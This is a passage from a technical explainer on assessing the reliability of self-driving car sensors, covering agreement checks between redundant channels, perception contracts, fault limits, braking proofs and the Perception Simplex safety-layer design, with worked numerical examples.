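A large total of test hours can also include little driving in the conditions that matter. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017) calculate in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* that a sensor must run for 19.2 million hours without an error to show that it makes less than one critical error in 10 million hours. They divide these hours in proportion to how often each kind of weather occurs, so snow, at 5%, gets 0.96 million. By the same method, an error-free record in snow would only show that the sensor makes less than one error in about 500,000 hours of snow, a limit 20 times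 the target rate.

### Estimating errors from differences: the three-cornered hat

Customer cars have no ground truth, and adding it with reference sensors and human labelling is too expensive for millions of hours of driving. But under one assumption, the differences between channels are enough to work out how accurate each channel is.

Physicists use the method to compare clocks when they do not know which clock is right, and call it the *three-cornered hat*. Let channels A, B and C measure the same distance many times. Their errors have variances σ_A², σ_B² and σ_C², and the assumption is that these errors are uncorrelated. The true distance drops out of the difference between two channels, so the variance of that difference is the sum of two error variances:

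- V_AB = σ_A² + σ_B²
- V_AC = σ_A² + σ_C²
- V_BC = σ_B² + σ_C²

The car can measure the three values on the left. Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third leaves 2σ_A², so

σ_A² = (V_AB + V_AC − V_BC) / 2

The formulas for B and C follow in the same way. A constant offset does not change a variance, so the method cannot detect a channel that always reads 3 m too long.

Now suppose that A and B have a shared error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, for instance because they use the same imprecise timestamps. All three channels also have private errors of 0.1 m. The shared error cancels in the difference between A and B, so V_AB = 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. It remains in the other two differences, so V_AC = V_BC = 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.27. The formula then gives:

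| Channel | True standard deviation | Estimate from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51 m | 0.10 m |
| B | 0.51 m | 0.10 m |
| C | 0.10 m | 0.51 m |

The estimates rank the channels in reverse order of accuracy. If the car weights the channels by estimated accuracy, A and B each get 26 times the weight of C. The fused distance then has an error of about 0.5 m, five times that of C alone.

More data does not correct this. Removing the shared error from A and B and adding the same error with the opposite sign to C would leave every difference between the channels unchanged, so no analysis of the differences can tell the two cases apart.

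Correlated errors are sometimes detectable from the method's results. If A picks up half of the shared error and B picks up all of it, the formula returns a negative variance for A, which is impossible if the errors are independent. When A and B pick up the shared error equally, as in the table, all the results look normal.

A fourth channel, D, lets us check the assumption. If all the errors are uncorrelated, V_AB + V_CD must equal V_AC + V_BD, because both sums contain each of the four variances once. If A and B share the 0.5 m error and D also has a private error of 0.1 m, the first sum is 0.04 and the second is 0.54. The sums differ, so some errors must be correlated. But the same numbers would result if C and D shared the error instead, so the differences cannot show which pair to trust.

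### Learning how often sensors miss objects

For safety, whether a sensor detects an object at all often matters more than how precisely it measures the distance. *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for estimating how reliably sensors detect objects, using only the sensors' outputs. The method records, at each moment, which sensors report at least one object in a fixed area near the car.

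The statistical model treats the truth as unknown. Its parameters are the probability p_obj that the area contains an object, each sensor's probability of reporting an object that is there, and each sensor's probability of reporting one that is not. If the sensors err independently, the probability of any pattern of reports is

P(pattern) = p_obj × P(pattern, given an object) + (1 − p_obj) × P(pattern, given no object)

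where each conditional probability is a product with one factor per sensor. Bayesian inference then finds the parameter values that make the recorded patterns plausible, along with the uncertainty about each value.

Three sensors can produce eight patterns, whose frequencies must add up to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns (three detection probabilities, three false-alarm probabilities and p_obj), so estimating them uses all seven numbers and the assumption of independence can't be tested. Five sensors supply 31 numbers for 11 unknowns, which is enough to estimate some dependence, so Berk and colleagues add parameters for dependent errors.

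Shared errors can mislead this method in the same way as the three-cornered hat. Suppose a fleet records these patterns:

| Who reports an object | Share of moments |
|---|---|
| Camera, lidar and radar | 45% |
| Radar only | 5% |
| None | 50% |

One explanation is that an object is present half of the time, and the camera and lidar both miss the same tenth of these objects because they are dark. Another is that an object is present only 45% of the time, and the radar reports a false one in about 9% of the remaining moments. Both explanations fit the data perfectly. A model that assumes independent errors can represent only the second, so under that model the camera and lidar appear flawless and the radar appears to give false alarms. A model that allows dependence can represent both, but the assumptions the engineer built into it then determine which is more probable.

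The 2019 study tested the method on synthetic data with known ground truth. The method estimated the reliabilities correctly as long as the model of the dependence was adequate. According to the study, the main challenge is checking whether the model is adequate without ground truth.

In *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities Without Ground Truth*, Kryda, Berk and colleagues (2021) tested the method on recordings from five real sensors with overlapping fields of view. They measured the sensors' reliabilities against ground truth from a high-resolution lidar and human labelling. The method's estimates did not match the measured reliabilities exactly but had the same order of magnitude.

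Whether order-of-magnitude accuracy is good enough depends on the quantity being estimated. If a false-alarm probability is estimated at 1%, the true value might be 3%, but the estimate is still a useful first indication. For a detection probability, this accuracy is of little use. The values 0.9 and 0.99 have the same order of magnitude, but a sensor with a detection probability of 0.9 misses ten times as many objects as one with 0.99.

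Before the method can start, software has to match the objects that different sensors detect and turn the lists of objects into yes-or-no reports. Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Associating sensor data and reference truth labels*, track each object over time, then use a clustering algorithm to group nearby objects from different sensors. As in a consistency test, a matching mistake can look like a sensor error.

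In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) later applied a complete pipeline of this kind to object data from the driverless taxi company Waymo. The pipeline could produce estimates close to the true reliabilities, but the results were not robust to changes in its parameters. The researchers could see which settings worked because they had labelled data. An engineer with only fleet data would get a different estimate from each setting and have no true value to check them against.

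## How can an agreement check enter a safety proof?

Driving data cannot show in advance that simultaneous faults in redundant channels are rare enough, so a safety proof has to assume the fault limit. The proof can still use an agreement check if it states that assumption separately and specifies what the car does when the check fails.

### The conditional guarantee

Take a camera and a lidar with ε = 0.2 m, δ = 0.3 m and a fault limit of f = 1. The sound form of the claim has two parts:

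- If at most one channel is faulty on this input and the two readings agree, each reading's error is at most b = ε + δ = 0.5 m.
- If the readings disagree, the car switches to a fallback that is safe without this bound.

Together with the fault limit, this gives four cases:

| | Readings agree | Readings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| At most one channel faulty | Error at most 0.5 m | Fallback |
| Both channels faulty | Error of any size, and no alarm | Fallback |

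The fallback has to work in both cells on the right, so it should depend on the disagreeing readings as little as possible. The lower left cell is the dangerous one because the car acts on a wrong distance and nothing triggers the fallback. The proof has to show that this case is rare enough.

### Why a passed check cannot support the fault limit

Agreement on millions of frames does not establish that the channels are almost never wrong together. Suppose the camera and lidar in one fleet are never faulty together, while those in another share an error of 3 m on one frame in 1,000. If the fleets' other faults are the same, both record the same passed and failed checks, so it is impossible to tell from these records which fleet has the shared error.

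Bayes' rule gives the effect of a single passed check:

P(both faulty, given a pass) = P(both faulty) × P(pass, given both faulty) / P(pass)

Suppose both channels are faulty on 0.001% of inputs, half of these joint faults produce matching readings, and nearly all checks pass. A pass then halves the probability of a joint fault to about 0.0005%, but both the 0.001% and the one half have to come from other evidence, such as labelled drives. If all joint faults produce matching readings, a pass does not reduce the probability.

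Labelling can introduce the same mistake. A company might save money by treating every frame on which the channels agree as correctly labelled. Its data would then show no shared errors, so a test on that data would confirm the fault limit however often both channels were wrong.

A record of checks can show that a fault limit is wrong, though. For example, f = 1 is wrong if three channels all disagree with each other and δ is at least 2ε.

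### Braking on a certified distance

Let the car now drive at 15 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, brake at 6 m/s² and read its sensors ten times a second. After a reading, it needs up to 0.2 s to compute a decision and build up brake pressure. If it decides to drive on, its next chance to order braking comes 0.1 s later, so the proof has to allow for a delay of 0.3 s. The distance it needs is

15 × 0.3 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 4.5 + 18.75 = 23.25 m

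With b = 0.5 m, the car must brake whenever the estimate is 23.75 m or less. If the estimate is higher, the car drives on only if the check passes.

Suppose the car drives on. If the fault limit holds, the obstacle is more than 23.25 m away. By the next reading, the car has covered 1.5 m, so the gap is still more than 21.75 m. If the car orders braking then, it rolls another 3 m and brakes for 18.75 m, a total of 21.75 m, so it stops in time whether the trigger was a short distance, a failed check or a missing reading. The same reasoning applies at every reading, so the car never hits the obstacle as long as it starts far enough away and the fault limit holds whenever it decides to drive on.

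*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure in a more general form. In its design, a simple, verifiable safety layer supervises a learned driving system. The proof assumes that the car starts within a set of states where the safety layer always has a safe action available, and that this action keeps the car within the set. For the braking car, the set contains every combination of speed and distance from which it can still stop.

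### What the car can do when the channels disagree

Braking at the first failed check is safe for this obstacle but may be impractical. If the check fails without good reason on one frame in 1,000, a car that reads its sensors ten times a second gets 36 false alarms an hour.

The car can instead rely for a short time on the last certified distance. Suppose the channels agreed at 40.0 m and have disagreed since. The obstacle was at least 39.5 m away at that moment, and the car has covered 15 m in each second since, so after t seconds the distance is at least

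39.5 − 15t

The car may drive on while this lower bound is above 23.25 m. The bound is 24.5 m after 1.0 s and 23.0 m after 1.1 s, so the car can keep driving through ten failed checks in a row but has to brake at the eleventh. It then stops at least 1.25 m before the obstacle. If the channels agree again before then, the calculation restarts from the new distance.

This calculation assumes that the obstacle does not move towards the car. If it might approach at up to 2 m/s, the gap shrinks by up to 17 m each second. The obstacle can also cover 5.6 m during the 0.3 s delay and the 2.5 s of braking, so the car needs 28.85 m instead of 23.25 m and has to brake at the seventh failed check. The proof also depends on the speed sensor, because the distance travelled must be right. If the channels shared an error at the last passed check, the calculation starts from a wrong value.

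A more serious problem is that the certified distance applies to only one obstacle. If a pedestrian steps out in front of that obstacle, the camera may report 24 m while the lidar still reports 38 m, and the old distance doesn't account for the pedestrian. The car can guard against this by also using the shorter of the two current readings. As long as at least one channel is nonfaulty, the nearest obstacle is no closer than that reading minus ε. This lower bound holds even when the channels disagree, but it again depends on the fault limit.

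Stopping can also be unsafe, because a car that brakes hard on a motorway may be hit from behind. In Bansal and colleagues' design, the safety layer therefore first sends the violated constraint, such as the position of an obstacle, to the learned planner so that it can replan. The car follows the new plan only if the safety layer can verify it, and otherwise brakes. They prove that the chosen action always meets the safety constraints, provided that verification never passes an unsafe action and a safe one is always available. The proof covers a collision from behind only if the engineers included the traffic behind the car in those constraints.

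### From risk per frame to risk per hour

Let q be the probability that, on a given frame, the check passes although the error is larger than b. At ten frames a second, an hour has 36,000 frames. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule known as the *union bound*. This gives

P(at least one such frame in an hour) ≤ 36,000 × q

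For q = 10⁻⁸, or one in 100 million, the limit is 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, or once in about 2,800 hours.

The union bound holds even if frames are not independent, which matters because perception errors usually last for many frames. If the bad frames were independent, the true probability would be almost exactly 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. If they always came in runs of 50 within an hour, the same number of bad frames would fall in fewer hours, so the probability would be at most 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ and the union bound would be too high.

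Like the earlier averages, q can hide a much higher risk in one condition. If all the bad frames occur in fog and fog makes up 1% of driving, the limit for an hour in fog is 3.6%.

Under this bound, a target of one dangerous error in a billion hours requires q to be about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ per frame. Two channels that are each faulty on one frame in 1,000, with a correlation of 0.01, are faulty together on about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ of frames. If all of these joint faults pass the check, the bound is 0.4 per hour. Not every such frame leads to a crash, but a proof can use this only with evidence of how often harmful errors occur.

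The probabilities that other assumptions fail are added to the same sum. The probability of a collision in an hour is at most 36,000q, plus the probability that the fallback fails when the car needs it, plus the probability that the brakes or the assumptions about the obstacle fail. Again, these failures don't have to be independent.

### Building a perception contract from data

An agreement check gives an error bound while the car drives. A perception contract, the stated bound that the rest of the proof takes as given, usually comes from labelled data before the car drives. Li and colleagues represent the contract by a centre and a radius for each true state, and build it as follows:

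1. Choose a target, for example that 98% of estimates should lie inside the contract, and an allowance for sampling error, such as one percentage point.
2. Draw random states and environments, and record the perception system's estimate for each.
3. Fit a function that predicts the average estimate for each true state. This is the centre.
4. Measure how far each recorded estimate lies from the centre.
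5. Fit a radius that is large enough for 99% of the recorded estimates, the target plus the allowance.

They justify the allowance with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured share can lie from the true one. If p̂ is the share of n samples inside the contract, the true share p satisfies, with confidence 1 − α,

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

For 95% confidence and an allowance of one percentage point, this takes about 15,000 samples. Strictly, the inequality applies only to a contract fixed before sampling. The method fits the contract to the same samples it uses for p̂, so a developer should measure p̂ again on fresh data.

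The result is weaker than a contract, which by definition requires every estimate to conform. At 98% conformance, a car that reads its sensors ten times a second would average 720 frames an hour outside the contract. Reaching q = 10⁻⁸ would require a record of about 300 million independent frames, even if none of them violated the contract.

A contract can conform well and still be too wide for the controller. The algorithm then restricts the range of states and environments and builds a new contract, until it has a proof or a counterexample. In their study of automated landing, Li and colleagues found that conditions such as a low sun could make the system unsafe. A proof that excludes a low sun is still useful, but the aircraft needs a reliable way to detect when the sun is low.

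### Inverse contracts, and agreement as one of them

A perception contract starts from the true distance and limits the estimate, but while driving, the car has the estimate and needs to know which true distances are possible. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) uses the term *inverse perception contract* for a map from each estimate to a set that should contain the true value.

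One method trains a neural network to output an ellipsoid that should contain the true value. Training penalizes the network when the true value lies outside the ellipsoid, and also penalizes large ellipsoids, because one that covered every possible value would be useless. For independent samples, the method has a proven upper bound on how often the true value lies outside. This bound contains a term that grows with the number of parameters in the network, so for a large network it may be too loose to be useful without a very large data set.

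In their experiment, a quadcopter used a camera to find a landing pad. Most of the error arose because the camera was not synchronized with the system that tracked the quadcopter's position. The ellipsoid missed the true position on fewer than 0.2% of test samples. The quadcopter landed safely when its controller used the ellipsoids, but not when the controller used the estimates alone.

An agreement check can supply an inverse contract without a neural network. For the readings of 20.0 and 20.3 m in the earlier fusion example, it returns the interval from 19.8 to 20.5 m. It computes this interval with a short formula that engineers can prove correct, though they still need data to justify ε and the fault limit.

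Agreement can also narrow a learned contract. Suppose a learned inverse contract for the camera gives an interval of 18.9 to 20.4 m, and the agreement check gives 19.8 to 20.5 m. If both intervals contain the true distance, it lies in their overlap, between 19.8 and 20.4 m. But the overlap misses the true distance whenever either interval does, so the miss rates can add up. If the learned interval misses on 0.2% of inputs and the agreement interval on 0.001%, the overlap may miss on as many as 0.201%. Using the overlap could therefore make a miss about 200 times as likely as using the agreement interval alone, while shortening that interval by only 0.1 m. The overlap is worth using only if both sources are about equally reliable. If the intervals do not overlap at all, at least one of the assumptions is wrong and the car should use its fallback.

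A third option avoids the fault limit. The developer takes labelled frames, keeps only those on which the channels agree, and measures the error on them. The resulting bound is on the error given agreement and includes shared errors as often as they occur in the data. Filtering removes many large errors that only one channel makes, so the bound can be much tighter than for a single channel. But if 9,900 independent frames pass the check and none has an error above b, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that such errors occur in less than 0.03% of passed checks, which still allows about 11 bad frames an hour.

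### Acting on the riskiest possible state

The correction method of Miao and colleagues also uses a kind of inverse contract. They call the set of true states that fit an estimate the *preimage* of the contract, and the controller acts on the riskiest state in that set. If the contract allows an error of 1 m and the estimated distance to an obstacle is 20 m, the preimage runs from 19 to 21 m, and the controller acts as if the obstacle were 19 m away.

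They prove that this keeps the car safe if the perception system conforms to the contract and any action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition is easy to meet for distance to an obstacle, since a car that brakes in time for an obstacle at 19 m also brakes in time for one at 21 m. It is harder to meet for lane keeping if risk means distance from the centre of the lane, because a car that may be at either edge has two risky states that require steering in opposite directions.

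They trained a network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates to generate possible true states directly, rather than computing the preimage from a contract. On test data, the generated set contained the true state in 91.2% of cases, far below what a safety proof needs. With the correction, the car took only 2.8% longer on average to complete the scenarios. An agreement check could help by removing generated states that conflict with a second sensor, but removing the true state by mistake would make the car less safe.

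### Guarantees about guarantees

A bound from data involves two kinds of uncertainty. A car may have bad luck on a given drive, and the developer may have had bad luck with the data. Peper and colleagues keep them apart in a nested guarantee:

P over data sets [ P over drives (the drive is safe) ≥ 1 − β ] ≥ 1 − α

The method divides the possible states into small cells and counts how often perception returns each estimate in each cell. It then computes a confidence interval for each probability, since the measured frequencies are not exact. A program called a model checker finds the combination of probabilities within these intervals that makes the system least safe. That combination gives β. The risk that the intervals do not contain the true probabilities is α.

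To cover a new environment, they collect more data there and compute the probability 1 − γ that its true error frequencies also lie within the original intervals. Wider intervals raise this probability, but they also give the model checker a wider range of values to search for dangerous combinations, so the guaranteed level of safety falls.

In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a target despite noisy estimates of the target's position. The model checker guaranteed success in at least 58% of runs. The agent succeeded every time in four test sets from the original environment, so the guarantee was valid but very cautious. For these sets, 1 − γ was between 0.65 and 0.78, and it was zero for ten environments with a strong shift in the estimates. The experiment left out smaller shifts, for which an engineer would most need the method, because it was unclear whether they should count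 as new environments.

The reported values of 1 − γ are also medians over all cells, so up to half of the cells may fit worse. The theorem as stated requires all the cells to match at once, so even the lowest value among them, which Peper and colleagues describe as a conservative alternative, is too optimistic. If each of 576 cells matched independently with a probability of 99%, the probability that all of them matched would be 0.3%.

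For the braking car, a nested guarantee could be that the developer is 95% confident that q is at most 10⁻⁸. This does not mean that the risk per frame is 10⁻⁸, because q could be much larger in the remaining 5% of cases. The proof therefore has to include both numbers.

### Combining confidence in several assumptions

So far the proof has treated its assumptions as fixed. While the system runs, *confidence composition* estimates how likely each assumption is to hold. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) uses a separate monitor for each assumption behind a verification result and combines the monitors' confidence values according to the logic of the proof. It treats the assumptions as conditionally independent and suggests relaxing this condition with *copulas*, functions that describe how random quantities depend on one another.

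How much independence matters depends on how the proof combines its assumptions. Suppose one monitor gives 99% confidence that the fault limit holds, another gives 98% confidence that the obstacle is stationary, and the braking proof needs both assumptions. If they are independent, the combined confidence is 0.99 × 0.98, or 97.02%. Without independence, the union bound still gives at least 97%, which is only 0.02 percentage points lower.

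Now suppose that one monitor gives 99% confidence that the camera is nonfaulty and another gives 98% confidence that the lidar is. The fault limit requires only that at least one of them is nonfaulty. Assuming independence, the confidence that this holds is 99.98%, but without that assumption it is only guaranteed to be at least 99%. Combining monitors therefore works well when several different assumptions must all hold, but shared errors remain a problem if the proof relies on one channel being right when another is wrong.

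The monitors' values must also be well calibrated, meaning that an assumption should hold in 99% of the cases where its monitor outputs 99%. Checking this for the fault limit again requires labelled examples of joint faults.

### Relying on one channel that engineers can analyse

A designer can avoid the fault limit by making one channel simple enough to analyse. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) adds such a channel to a conventional self-driving system. The learned system still drives, but a safety layer looks for obstacles in the lidar data with a geometric algorithm and brakes if the learned system has missed one that the car might hit.

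The lidar sends out beams at different vertical angles. The algorithm computes the slope between neighbouring points, starting from the ground. On a flat road the slope is close to zero. The algorithm marks an obstacle where the slope changes by more than a threshold, such as 10 degrees. Bansal and colleagues derive a *detectability model* from the geometry of the beams: the algorithm always separates an obstacle from the ground if its height is at least kx + c, where x is its distance and k and c depend on the lidar and the algorithm.

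This model gives the greatest distance D at which the car is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height. After the designer subtracts a safety margin, the car has to be able to stop within D. With deceleration a and delay L, the stopping distance is vL + v²/(2a), so the highest safe speed is

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

For the braking car, D = 23.25 m gives 15 m/s, as expected. In the simulation by Bansal and colleagues, the limit was 17.71 m/s for an obstacle 0.75 m high. Below this speed, a car whose learned detector had been deliberately blinded avoided collisions in the same situations as a car that braked from the start.

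The safety layer compares two channels, but its guarantee comes from the geometric algorithm, not from their agreement. When both channels report a clear road, the report is reliable only because the geometric algorithm would have detected an obstacle. The proof would hold even if the learned channel were wrong on every input. The geometric algorithm resembles the nearly perfect second channel that Littlewood and Rushby describe.

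The analysis makes the remaining assumptions easier to see, and some of them are strong:

- Every lidar beam that hits a solid object must return a strong enough signal. Fog, dust, rain and very dark, shiny or transparent surfaces can violate this.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for the beams to hit it, which means about 17 cm at a distance of 75 m for one of the lidars studied.
- At least one beam must hit the ground in front of the obstacle.
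- The obstacle must be stationary or moving away.
- The channel may underestimate the distance, but any overestimate must have a known limit.

As a rule of thumb, Bansal and colleagues reduce the lidar's range by a factor of 10 in haze and 100 in dense fog. A range of 100 m would shrink to 10 m in haze, limiting the car to 9.3 m/s, and to 1 m in dense fog, limiting it to 2.1 m/s. The car would also need a reliable measurement of visibility. Its braking power matters as much. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², stopping from 15 m/s takes 32.6 m instead of 23.25 m. The original design treats the vehicle's control capabilities as constant. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the design to landing air taxis and replaces such static assumptions.

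The detectability model covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground, while the complete algorithm also groups points and filters noise. Bansal and colleagues therefore tested the whole algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison counted 163 as possibly missed. After inspecting these by hand, they attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to an object that the algorithm had split in two, which left no missed obstacles. This supports the model in clear weather. The test allowed the algorithm to overestimate distances by 10 cm plus 5%, which is more than 1 m at 21 m, so a proof based on that tolerance would need a larger margin than the 0.1 m in the simulation.

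The override is also limited to obstacles that the learned system misses. If a deer jumps onto the road and the learned system does not detect it, the safety layer brakes. Once the learned system detects the deer, the safety layer returns control, even if the car then hits the deer, because that may be better than swerving into traffic.

The geometric channel has no lane information, so it brakes for obstacles beside the car's path as well as in it. In the 2026 design, Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use the learned system's lane detection. The car then brakes for obstacles in its own lane, releases the throttle for those in the next lane and ignores the rest. They allow this because lane detection is "independent" of obstacle detection, by which they mean that neither uses the other's output. They do not let the safety layer use anything that the learned obstacle detector depends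 on, because one fault could then disable both.

Under this definition, two functions can be independent and still fail together. The guarantee covers a faulty obstacle detector only while lane detection is correct. If both are faulty, the new design can be less safe than the old one. Suppose a lane fault causes a dangerous action through the planner with probability 0.1 and corrupts the safety layer with probability 0.5, and an undetected obstacle causes a dangerous action with probability 0.9. By their formulas, the risk is 0.1 with the original safety layer, about 0.5 with the new one and 0.91 with no safety layer. In their test system, a single neural network detects both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data, so a low sun could affect both at the same time.
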